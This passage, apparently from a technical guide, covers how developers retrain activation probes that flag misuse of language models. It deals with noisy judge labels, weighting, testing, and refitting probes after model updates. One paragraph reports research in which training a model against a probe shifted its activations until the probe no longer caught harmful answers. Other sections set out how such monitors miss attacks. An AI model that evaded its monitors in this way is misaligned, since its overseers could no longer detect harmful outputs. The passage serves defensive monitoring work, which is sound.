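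Wrong labels also make it harder to choose between probes. If the validation set has the same errors as the training set, the probe that scores best on it may be the one that best reproduces those errors. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose two methods in advance for their noise tests. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that apparent wins on very noisy datasets disappeared when they chose the method by its validation score instead of its test score.

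### Whether a probe can outperform its judge

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation asks whether a capable model can learn a task better than the weaker model that labels its training data. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller ones. It measured the share of the performance gap recovered,

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

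where the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 70%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 25% of the gap.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. But they recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer, a task closer to applying a policy.

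Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, reduced the copying. For the smallest teacher and largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made little difference or even hurt performance on some datasets and when the teacher and student were close in size.

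EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models in 2024. Llama 3 8B again outperformed its much smaller teacher, Qwen1.5 0.5B, across 21 datasets. Of the changes EleutherAI tried, only adding a confidence loss showed signs of helping consistently.

These students were whole language models, whereas a probe learns only from a model's activations. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also trained linear probes on the models' final activations. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model, and probes trained on the teacher's labels did worse. Fine-tuning the model on the teacher's labels first, then training a probe on correct labels, gave 78%. A developer can't easily use this method for monitoring, because fine-tuning would change the model that users talk to.

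A theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) fits probes more closely, because its student also learns a simple function on top of fixed activations. If E measures the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, then

E(student, truth) ≤ E(teacher, truth) − E(student, teacher).

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least as much as the two differ. If the teacher is a judge with an error of 0.10, and the student is a probe that differs from it by 0.04, the probe's error is at most 0.06. This guarantee holds if the student can learn the true function and the functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. Training then finds the function in the set nearest to the teacher's labels, which is closer to the truth than the labels are. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding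 the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extended the guarantee to a loss related to cross-entropy. They also warn that training the student too hard on the teacher's labels can cancel the gain.

The theorem also shows that a probe won't improve on its judge where the judge's mistakes follow a rule the probe can easily reproduce, such as "exploit code is harmful". The guaranteed gain grows with the difference between the probe and the judge, and these mistakes add nothing to that difference. Scattered mistakes do add to it, because the probe can't reproduce them.

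No one seems to have tested directly whether a misuse probe can outperform the judge that labelled its data. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe missed 8.58% of short attacks, the same share as Flash, and wrongly flagged 6.71% of short hard negatives, less than half of Flash's rate. But cybersecurity experts, rather than Flash, labelled its training data for such prompts. The result does suggest that activations contain enough information for a probe to avoid some of a judge's mistakes if it is trained on better labels. McKenzie and colleagues' results don't answer the question either, because GPT-4o labelled both their training and their test data.

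### Reviewing the judge's positives by hand

The most direct remedy is to have people read every exchange the judge marks as harmful, which is 346 exchanges in the running example. At the time and cost per reading assumed earlier, reading each one twice takes about 35 hours and costs about $1,400. Reading all 100,000 exchanges twice would take 10,000 hours.

If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 46 harmful exchanges and clear 300 benign ones. The number of wrong labels then falls from 304 to four, which are the harmful exchanges the judge missed. The 300 cleared exchanges are also useful in training as hard negatives. A capable language model mislabelled them as harmful, and the correct labels train the probe not to make the same mistake.

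If reviewers decide 5% of the cases wrongly, about 15 benign exchanges keep their harmful label and two harmful ones are wrongly relabelled benign. With the judge's four misses, that makes 21 errors, fewer than the 50 that would result from labelling everything benign. About three quarters of the remaining positives are correct, and by the k²/n rule they are worth about 33 clean examples instead of six.

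| How the developer labels the 100,000 exchanges | Harmful, labelled harmful | Benign, labelled harmful | Harmful, labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything benign | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Uses the judge's labels | 46 | 300 | 4 |
| Discards the judge's positives | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Reviews the positives, 5% wrong | 44 | 15 | 6 |
| Reviews the positives, none wrong | 46 | 0 | 4 |

A developer without reviewers can discard the exchanges the judge labelled as attacks and treat the rest as benign. This removes most of the wrong labels at no extra cost, but it also removes the 300 benign exchanges that most resemble attacks. Labelling every exchange benign keeps those 300 with the correct label. Discarding is therefore better if the developer is more worried about missed attacks, and labelling everything benign is better if the developer is more worried about false alarms.

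The cost of review grows with the sample. A million exchanges would produce about 3,460 positives, which would cost about $14,000 to review. The developer could review a random tenth of the positives and discard the rest, or start with the ones that would change the probe most.

### Adding a second judge

A second judge costs less than human review and works well if its mistakes differ from the first judge's. The developer could accept a harmful label only when both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro assign it. Pro wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts and missed 16% of short attacks. If the two judges' errors were independent, both would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 100,000 exchanges and correctly flag 38 of the 50 harmful ones.

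The two models' errors can't be fully independent, because both have trouble with hard negatives. Pro wrongly flagged 6.71% of the short hard negatives. Even if the models erred independently on questions of equal difficulty, both would wrongly flag about 19 of the 2,000 security questions assumed above. If their errors overlapped as much as their error rates allow, both would wrongly flag about 150. The overlap for two models from the same company is probably somewhere in between, so the developer should measure it on a few hundred reviewed hard negatives before relying on their agreement.

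Requiring agreement also loses about eight harmful exchanges that Flash alone would have found. It is better to use disagreement to choose which exchanges people read. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes LAFT, a 2023 method that compares each original label with one from a language model, sorts the data into clean, ambiguous and noisy groups, and trains on each group differently.

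A different kind of classifier may be more useful for checking the judge's labels than another prompted model. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language-model monitor improved detection even when the monitor was the weaker of the two, which suggests that the probe and the monitor made different errors. The existing probe can therefore flag doubtful judge labels for people to check.

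### Correcting the loss

If the developer knows a and b, it can build the noise formula into training. It replaces the probe's score p in the cross-entropy with

q = (1 − a − b)p + b

and compares q with the judge's label. The probe then learns p, the probability of actual harm, while q accounts for the judge's mistakes. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) applies the same idea, called forward correction, to predicting words. It relies on an earlier proof that the corrected loss on noisy labels has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on correct ones. Curated examples with reliable labels don't need the correction.

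When harm is rare, the method depends heavily on b. The judge marks 346 of the 100,000 exchanges as harmful. If the developer believes that b is 0.25%, it attributes about 250 of these to false positives and estimates from the rest that about 105 exchanges are harmful, twice the true number. If it believes that b is 0.35%, it expects 350 false positives, more than the judge marked in total, and estimates that no exchange is harmful. Reviewing the positives among 10,000 random exchanges would yield only about 30 false positives, too few to narrow b beyond a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.4%.

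Reviewing all 346 positives would determine b almost exactly for this sample, but then the developer would have the correct labels and wouldn't need the correction. The method makes more sense when the developer reviews one sample and applies the estimated rates to a much larger one.

Even exact average error rates don't correct for errors concentrated in one kind of question. A correction with b = 0.003 is far too weak for questions with exploit code, which the judge flags 93% of the time in the example. The developer could estimate separate rates for topics or formats, if it knows which ones matter. For any group where a + b exceeds 1, correcting the labels themselves would work better.

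### Confident learning

Another approach is to look for labels that contradict the rest of the data. In confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper, the developer divides the training set into parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the others. The developer then averages the harm scores of the exchanges labelled harmful. If the average is 0.6, any exchange labelled benign that scores above 0.6 is suspect. The developer tests harmful labels the same way, using the probability that an exchange is benign. All the suspect exchanges can then be removed or have their labels checked.

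Scoring each part of the data with a probe trained on the other parts works well for finding isolated labelling mistakes. If the judge flags one recipe among thousands, a probe trained on the other recipes will give it a low score. The method works badly for the 280 questions with exploit code, because each part of the data contains many of them, so the probe learns the mistake from the other parts and repeats it. The method also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. The same assumption makes the noise formula too simple for a judge.

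A developer can reduce this problem by scoring the traffic with a probe trained only on curated data, not on the judge's labels. The developer still shouldn't automatically delete examples flagged as mislabelled. The judge may correctly label a new kind of attack that the probe scores low, so deletion would remove the examples most useful for retraining. In the CoLA result, the probe's disagreements with the labels led researchers to real errors, but the probe was no more accurate than the labels across the whole dataset. Its scores are therefore more useful for deciding which labels to review first than for replacing them.

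### Dropping ambiguous cases

Leaving out doubtful cases, as McKenzie and colleagues did, probably removes many wrong labels, but it can leave the probe's decision boundary undetermined. Suppose the activations vary along a single line, with clearly benign exchanges below −2 and clearly harmful ones above +2. If the developer drops everything in between, boundaries at −1.5 and +1.5 both fit the training data perfectly, but they would classify every live exchange between those two points differently. Hard negatives are likely to fall in that range.

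If the developer filters the test set in the same way, both boundaries will score perfectly and the developer won't notice the problem. Filtering also keeps any wrong label that the judge gave with high confidence. If it confidently labels exploit code as harmful, all 280 wrong labels will pass the filter.

Dropping doubtful cases is still better than training on labels that are little more than guesses. A developer can leave these cases out of the first retraining, have reviewers label a few hundred of them, and then add those back.

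## Mixing live traffic with curated data and fitting the probe

After labelling its live exchanges, the developer has to decide how to combine them with curated data and how much weight to give each example. Google DeepMind has published the most detailed recipe for a probe trained partly on live traffic, though it used little live traffic.

### Google DeepMind's mixture

Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short cyberattack prompts, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. To balance the mixture, they used only a fraction of the cyber and multi-turn examples they had. Some of the benign prompts are random coding and chat traffic with personal details removed, and the rest come from datasets used in Gemini's later training. Since benign prompts make up about 38% of the mixture, live traffic makes up less than that.

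They report no judge labels for the traffic and treat it as benign because of its source. This shortcut matters little at this scale, because even 1,206 live prompts would contain only 0.6 harmful ones on average at the running example's assumed prevalence of 0.05%.

One of the paper's tables marks both short and multi-turn hard negatives as training data, but the table of training set sizes lists neither. The 1,928 cyber prompts may include some, but the paper doesn't say so. This matters to anyone reproducing the method, because a probe trained without hard negatives can separate the two classes largely by whether a prompt is about security.

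Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This lowered their weighted test error by an average of 0.008 compared with a typical starting point, while switching from a linear probe to the best alternative design lowered it by 0.039. Starting points matter little for a linear probe because its loss has no separate local minima where training could get stuck.

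Their linear probe may also have been poorly fitted. Its median AUROC on a set of public datasets was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes, so their cyber results may understate how well linear probes can perform. A developer with a linear probe should fit it with a standard logistic regression solver.

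### Why curated attacks stay in the mixture

A probe trained only on the running example's live traffic would have at most 50 harmful examples, many of them possibly from one attacker. It would learn to recognise those attacks, but for every other kind the training data would contain only benign exchanges on similar subjects, which would lower the probe's scores on those attacks. The new probe could then miss attacks that the old one caught, even as its false positive rate fell. The most serious requests, such as those from a competent attempt to make a biological weapon, may not appear in 100,000 exchanges, so only curated data can cover them.

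Curated benign prompts should stay too, so that the probe can't score well by merely distinguishing curated text from live text. A developer can also weaken this shortcut by pasting curated attacks into benign live conversations, much as Kramár and colleagues inserted harmful requests into large bodies of code for their long test prompts. This makes the attacks as long and cluttered as real traffic. The developer should paste in harmless requests the same way, or the probe may learn to detect where text was pasted in.

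### How many benign examples to add

In the spam experiment mentioned earlier, Tyagi and Heimersheim compared training on 1,750 negative examples with training on a balanced set. They repeated the comparison on MASK, using 340 honest answers as negatives. MASK is a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to contradict what it said when asked neutrally. The table gives the average gain from the larger set for the five best probes. Recall is at a false positive rate of 1%.

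| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

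With 50 or more positives, the gain in AUROC nearly disappeared, although the gain in recall on honesty was slightly larger. Recall fell on text messages, which the probes hadn't seen in training. Extra negatives therefore seem to help most when they resemble the traffic the probe will screen, as live exchanges do by definition.

Both tasks were easier than misuse detection in one respect, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the language model classified correctly and questions that it had answered correctly without pressure. A model may distinguish dangerous chemistry questions from safe ones less clearly.

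The 5,000 curated attacks assumed earlier are far outside the range where simply adding more negatives helped, but a new disguise that appears in only ten live exchanges is within it. The most useful negatives there are probably benign exchanges in the same style, since training on them helps keep the probe from flagging the style alone.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam from one to ten real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the real examples. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling the positives worked best. Multiplying them by ten or twenty made performance worse, especially with very few real examples, and some of the generated emails were nearly identical. A developer with ten real examples of a disguise could reasonably generate ten or twenty more,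 but two hundred would probably be too many.

### Class weights and sampling weights

Instead of discarding benign examples to balance the classes, a developer can keep them all and count each one less. With a weight vᵢ for example i, training minimises

Σ vᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) / Σ vᵢ

where ℓ is the cross-entropy. The weight can combine several factors. A class weight raises the influence of the rarer class. A sampling weight corrects for how the developer chose the exchange. Full inverse-probability weights are too uneven for training, but their square roots, about 6.9 for an audited exchange and 1.05 for an escalated one, keep some of the correction.

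It is often easier to set each source's total share of the weight and then divide it among that source's examples. The table shows this for the running sample after human review of the judge's positives, with 5,000 curated benign prompts added. The example counts are all assumed, and no experiment supports these exact shares.

| Source | Examples | Share of total weight | Weight of one example (curated attack = 1) |
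|---|---|---|---|
| Curated attacks | 5,000 | 40% | 1 |
| Live attacks confirmed by reviewers | 46 | 10% | 27 |
| Live exchanges the judge called benign | 99,654 | 30% | 0.04 |
| Live exchanges the judge wrongly flagged | 300 | 10% | 4 |
| Curated benign prompts | 5,000 | 10% | 0.25 |

The four attacks that the judge missed are among the 99,654, but they do little damage at a weight of 0.04 each. A mistake among the 46 confirmed attacks is far more serious, because each counts as much as 27 curated attacks. That weight would also magnify the effect of near-duplicates among the 46, so the developer should remove them first.

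Drawing some examples more often has the same effect on average as giving them larger weights in the loss, but Tyagi and Heimersheim found that weighting the loss worked better for their linear probes.

Example weights also have less effect when a probe can fit every training example, because a loss close to zero stays small even when multiplied by 27. The mixture above has 110,000 examples, and a linear probe on all 46 layers of the earlier model has 188,417 parameters, probably enough to fit them all. Byrd and Lipton showed in 2019 that the influence of example weights on neural networks fades as training continues. Penalizing large probe parameters or stopping training early preserves more of that influence.

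### Correcting for the class ratio

A probe trained on a half-harmful mixture gives scores that are far too high for live traffic. The correction is easiest to apply before the sigmoid, to the logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)). By Bayes' rule, the logit is the sum of two terms:

z = ln[P(x | harmful) / P(x | benign)] + ln[P(harmful) / P(benign)].

The first term measures how much more typical the activations x are of harmful exchanges than of benign ones. The second depends only on how common the two classes are. To move from training to deployment, the developer replaces the second term. If W₁ and W₀ are the total weights of harmful and benign examples in training, and π is the prevalence in live traffic, then

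z_live = z − ln(W₁/W₀) + ln(π/(1 − π)).

In a mixture with equal total weights, ln(W₁/W₀) is zero. At the assumed prevalence of 0.05%, the last term is ln(0.0005/0.9995), so the developer subtracts about 7.6, which divides the odds by 1,999, as in the earlier comparison of selection rules. An exchange is then more likely harmful than not only if its training score is above 0.9995. Google DeepMind's mixture was 62% harmful, so if its examples had equal weights, the developer would subtract about 8.1 at the same prevalence.

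The correction changes only the constant b, so it doesn't change how the probe ranks exchanges. A developer that sets its threshold by the false positive rate on live traffic can skip it. Kramár and colleagues also adjust for the difference through their threshold, which they set by giving each kind of error a weight. When they raised the weight of a missed attack from 1 to 5 and kept the weight of a false alarm on ordinary traffic at 50, the linear probe's miss rate on short attacks fell from 29.93% to 13.69%. Its false positive rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0.06% to 1.05%.

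The correction does matter when another part of the system uses the logit. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the second stage adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the text classifier's. Suppose a developer retrains the probe with harmful examples at 10% of the total weight instead of 50%. The probe's logits fall by about ln 9, or 2.2, and the combined score falls by about 1.2. If the threshold stayed the same, the system would catch fewer attacks, even though the probe ranks exchanges as well as before.

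The formula assumes that harmful and benign exchanges each look the same in training as in live traffic. Curated attacks are often more obvious than real ones, so the corrected scores can still be wrong. The developer should treat these scores as approximate until it has compared them with labelled live exchanges.

### One label for a whole exchange

A judge's label covers a whole exchange, but a probe that can stop an answer partway has to score every token. Training every token on the exchange's label makes the probe score harmless openings at 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with two changes to the loss.

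First, they average the logits over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens. Let z̄ₜ be the average for the window ending at token t. One token with an unusually high logit then has little effect by itself. Second, they give each position a weight that grows with its smoothed logit:

rₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange and the temperature τ is 1. The loss for the exchange is

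Σₜ rₜ ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)).

Suppose a harmful answer has 300 harmless tokens with a smoothed logit of −4, followed by 50 harmful ones at +3. Ignoring the transition between them, the harmless tokens get only 0.5% of the weight, and the loss is 0.07. With equal weights, the loss would be 3.45, nearly all of it from the harmless tokens, and training would push the probe towards scoring them as harmful.

The same weights also increase the loss for false alarms. If a benign answer has logits of −4 at 334 positions and +3 at 16, the 16 get 98% of the weight and the loss is about 3.0, compared with 0.16 under equal weights. This heavier penalty suits a system in which a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer. Scoring all of a harmful exchange low still gives a high loss because the weights always add up to 1. A logit of −4 throughout gives a loss of about 4.

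Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the loss on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. The combination also did better than training on the highest score so far, a method in which only one position at a time influences the weights. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. When the probe is in use, the researchers replace the window with a running average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 logits.

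These settings come from training on synthetic exchanges, so it is unclear whether they suit live traffic. A harmful passage shorter than 16 tokens, such as a single command in a long answer, never fills the 16-token window. A developer whose policy covers such passages should try a shorter window.

### The cost of long conversations

Live traffic contains far longer conversations than most curated data, and training on them can take a lot of computing resources. Kramár and colleagues' long prompts had up to about a million tokens. At the activation size assumed earlier, a single layer's activations for a prompt of that length would take up about 8 gigabytes. Their full set of long prompts did not fit in their accelerators' memory, so they had to move data in and out during training, which therefore took 22 times the resources needed for short prompts.

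Adding long prompts to the training data cut an attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. The redesigned probe described earlier, which keeps the highest score from short windows, did nearly as well overall without long training prompts. Its overall weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts. It therefore makes sense for a developer to try a design that copes with length before paying for long training examples.

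Conversation length barely affects the compute needed to fit a linear probe that averages over tokens. The average of w·x over all tokens equals w times the average activation, so the developer can store one vector of about 8 kilobytes per conversation, whatever its length. The language model still has to process the whole conversation once. Unfortunately, this probe design misses harmful requests buried in long text.

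Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, which lets researchers try many probe designs quickly on smaller machines. Cunningham and colleagues instead recompute them during training, because moving the activations of every layer took longer than generating them again. The choice depends mainly on how many layers the probe reads. Recomputing also avoids storing users' conversations a second time as activations.

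### Starting from the old weights or from scratch

A developer can fit each new probe from scratch on the full mixture or continue training the old one. For a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights, both methods produce the same probe if they use the same data and training converges. The results differ if the developer stops training early or continues on new data alone.

McKenzie and colleagues got slightly better results by continuing to train the probe on deployment samples than by training on all the data together. But half of their samples were positive. With mostly benign live traffic, many passes over the new data alone would gradually lower the probe's scores and could erase what it had learned from curated attacks. Developers who continue training should therefore include curated attacks in every round or add a penalty λ‖w − w_old‖² to the loss. A larger λ keeps the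 new weights w closer to the old weights w_old.

Training the probe from scratch is the better default because fitting it takes little compute. It also removes the influence of labels that reviewers have since corrected and of exchanges that users have asked the developer to erase, which the old weights would retain. Continuing from the old weights makes the most sense when the old conversations no longer exist, because the weights then hold the only remaining information from them.

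### Refitting after a model update

A new model computes different activations for the same text, so the developer can't fit a new probe directly on activations saved from the old model. The developer has to run the stored text through the new model. If the new activations also have a different length, the old probe can't be applied to them.

Retention rules therefore limit how much live traffic a developer can reuse, but they don't limit curated data. A developer that deletes text after 30 days, labels exchanges at a steady rate and changes models every six months can refit the probe on only about a sixth of the live exchanges it labelled. If the probe scores responses, the developer also needs fresh exchanges, because the old labels still fit the old answers but the new model might have answered differently.

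An old probe's performance depends on how the model was updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on two open models for four tasks, including detecting harmful requests, and applied them unchanged to modified versions of the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices caused a drop that large in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model had first been quantised. For harmful requests, median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points across all updates. Probes applied to the response degraded more than those applied to the prompt, though this comparison covered only 12 cases.

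*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* seems to contradict this, but much of the apparent conflict may come from the choice of task. When its probes were applied to a model's successors, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Duan also used XSTest for one of the four tasks, and only 8% of cases on it had a large drop, compared with 57% for detecting personal details.

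The transferred probes also needed new thresholds. At the default threshold, they wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of benign but alarming prompts on models further trained on another model's reasoning, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. A developer who checked only how well the probes ranked prompts would have missed this problem.

In most cases, the information a probe needs survives an update. Duan found that new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A cheaper repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through both models and fits a matrix A and a constant vector c so that Ax + c approximates the old activation from the new activation x. It then applies the old probe to the result:

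w·(Ax + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + (w·c + b).

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe for the new model, so the repair adds no computation when the probe runs. If the developer fits the map by least squares, it can get the same weights without computing the matrix by using least squares to train the new probe to predict the old probe's logits. The texts can be public or synthetic, so the method preserves some of what the old probe learned from conversations even after the developer has deleted them.

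Duan's repair worked in all 111 cases that needed one. The standard was lenient, because a repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. For harmful requests, though, the repaired probes averaged an AUROC of at least 0.954, slightly above the original 0.951.

Similar maps can connect models of different sizes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, where they were nearly as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) extends this to maps between several layers at once. Both models in the first study are from the Pythia family and very small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to a new generation of a commercial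 model.

A mapped probe also carries over the old one's mistakes. It is a reasonable stopgap for the first days after an update, while the developer runs its remaining text through the new model and collects fresh traffic.

Old probes are least reliable if the developer has used their scores to train the language model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed probe shifted the models' activations so that the probe no longer detected harmful answers. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, its direction ended as much as 90 degrees from where it started. After such training, a developer should fit a new probe on labelled examples, because mapping the model's activations to the old ones would only restore a direction that the model has been trained to avoid.

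## Testing the retrained probe before it goes live

Before replacing the old probe with a retrained one, the developer has to check that the new probe raises fewer false alarms for new users and still catches the attacks the old one caught. The developer also has to check whether the new probe has learned the policy or only the judge's mistakes. These checks need more than one test set, and live traffic contains too few harmful exchanges to measure recall precisely.

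### Choosing the test sets

The developer can best measure false alarms on traffic that arrived after the training data and came from accounts that supplied none of it. A random split can put near-identical messages from one attacker in both the training and test sets. In the running example, which assumes 50 harmful exchanges in 100,000, one attacker might have sent 30 of the 50. If the developer randomly puts four fifths of the exchanges in the training set, about 24 of that attacker's messages go into training and six into the test set, where the probe flags them because they are near-copies of its training examples. Users also share prompt templates, so the developer should remove test exchanges that closely match a training exchange.

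Kramár and colleagues trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. They set thresholds using validation prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on prompts that were all about coding. A probe that had only learned the style of one product would do badly on this test. But the test doesn't show how the probe would perform on the product that supplied its training data. A developer that also deploys the probe there needs to test it on later traffic from both products.

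The second test set is a fixed collection of curated attacks that the developer reuses in every cycle and never trains on. The developer can use it to detect that a new probe has lost recall on an old kind of attack, even if nobody has tried that attack recently. Variants of the same request must not appear in both training and test data. Kramár and colleagues excluded 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because they shared a request with the short training data, which left 436.

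Hard negatives need their own test set because they are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the overall false positive rate much. If 2,000 of the assumed 100,000 exchanges are difficult security questions, wrongly flagging 10% of them would add only 0.2 percentage points to the probe's overall rate.

### Testing against the judge's labels

If the same judge labels the training and test data, the test measures how well the probe reproduces the judge's labels. With the error rates assumed earlier, the judge marks 346 exchanges in the running example as harmful, but only 46 of them are. A probe that flags exactly those 346 would get a perfect score. A probe that flags exactly the 50 harmful exchanges would have a measured recall of 13%, because it flags only 46 of the 346. A developer relying on this test would therefore release the first probe, even though the second makes no mistakes.

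The developer also needs test exchanges that are chosen without the judge and labelled by people who haven't seen its labels. If reviewers check only what the judge marked as harmful, the test set contains none of the attacks that the judge missed, and a probe that misses only those attacks would appear to have perfect recall. The developer should draw these exchanges at random or from sources such as user reports.

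### Weighting the errors

One probe may raise fewer false alarms while another misses fewer attacks, so the developer needs a rule for comparing them. Kramár and colleagues use a weighted average of the error rates,

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on test set i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They set each probe's threshold to minimise E on the validation data, then compare probes by E on the test data. By their description, the validation data contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected only the final comparison.

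In the running example, one missed attack counts as much as about 200 false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate has the larger weight. This is because the weights apply to rates, and harmful exchanges are rare. One missed attack raises the miss rate by 1/50 and adds 5/50 = 0.1 to the weighted sum, while one false alarm adds 50/99,950, or about 0.0005.

Changing the weights can change which classifier has the lower E. On short prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised fewer false alarms than Gemini 2.5 Flash but missed nearly twice as many attacks. With the weights above, Flash has the lower E, at 1.51% to Pro's 1.82%. If missed attacks are weighted 1 instead of 5, Pro has the lower E, at 0.74% to Flash's 0.98%. Neither model has a threshold to adjust, so their false alarm and miss rates are the same in both comparisons.

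Kramár and colleagues published their full comparison with both weights.

| | Place and error with a weight of 5 for missed attacks | Place and error with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1st, 2.04% | 8th, 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2nd, 2.21% | 4th, 0.94% |
| Their preferred probe | 6th, 2.64% | 2nd, 0.88% |
| Attention probe trained without long prompts | 9th, 3.53% | 3rd, 0.94% |
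| Linear probe | 13th, 6.18% | 9th, 1.63% |

With a weight of 1, the attention probe ranked third even though it missed 92.21% of long attacks. A good average can hide failure on one test set, so the developer also needs a minimum standard for each test set. Other developers can't reproduce these totals exactly. Applying the stated weights to Flash's published error rates on all nine test sets gives about 3.1%, not the reported 2.04%.

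Kramár and colleagues began with a weight of 1 and changed it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. They disclose the change, but a developer that adjusts weights after seeing results could make almost any probe score best. It is better to decide in advance how many interrupted users are as bad as one missed attack, and derive the weights from that.

### How many exchanges a test needs

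Suppose a test set contains 50 harmful exchanges and the probe catches 45. The standard error of the measured recall is √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or 4.2 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points. Reducing the margin to ±3 points requires about 384 harmful exchanges. At the assumed prevalence, finding that many would require a random sample of about 770,000 exchanges, so developers have to measure recall mainly on curated attacks.

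Small test sets also make published results imprecise. The percentages that Kramár and colleagues give for multi-turn hard negatives are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations. With a set that small, Flash's false positive rate of 19.67% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Comparing flag rates requires no labels, but it takes a lot of traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between flag rates of 0.05% and 0.10% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 47,000 exchanges in each of two independent groups. The groups would contain about 24 and 47 flagged exchanges.

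Testing many candidate probes on the same data makes the best one look better than it is. If 20 probes all have a true recall of 90% and make independent errors, the best will score about 97% on 50 harmful exchanges. The developer should therefore choose a candidate on validation data and use the test set only for the final check. For one of Kramár and colleagues' designs, the starting point with the lowest validation error had a test error of 4.5%, while the lowest test error from any starting point was 2.2%. Choosing by test error would have halved the reported error, partly through luck.

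### Running both probes on the same traffic

The developer can compare two probes with less traffic and fewer labels by running both on the same exchanges. When the probes agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. Suppose the old probe flags 1,045 of the assumed 100,000 exchanges, the new one flags 545, and both flag the same 495. Reviewers need to label only the 600 exchanges that one probe flags and the other doesn't.

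| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the old probe | 1 | 549 |
| Flagged only by the new probe | 4 | 46 |

With these assumed labels, the new probe catches three more harmful exchanges and raises 503 fewer false alarms. The developer doesn't need to know how many harmful exchanges the traffic contains to make this comparison, because exchanges that both probes catch or both miss don't affect the difference.

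The evidence for fewer false alarms is very strong, but the evidence for better recall is weak. If the probes were equally good at catching attacks, each harmful disagreement would be like a coin toss, and five of them would split at least as unevenly as four to one 38% of the time (McNemar's test). The smallest result that would reach the 5% level is six harmful disagreements that all favour the same probe.

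Pairing also reduces the number of exchanges needed to compare flag rates. In the best case, the new system flags everything the old one does, plus another 0.05% of traffic. About 16,000 exchanges would then be enough to detect the difference, instead of 94,000 in two separate groups.

Letting the judge label the disagreements could bias the comparison, because its error rates may differ between the two probes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied the same problem in comparisons between language models, measuring judge quality as recall minus false positive rate. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its quality was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can make the worse model appear better with high confidence.

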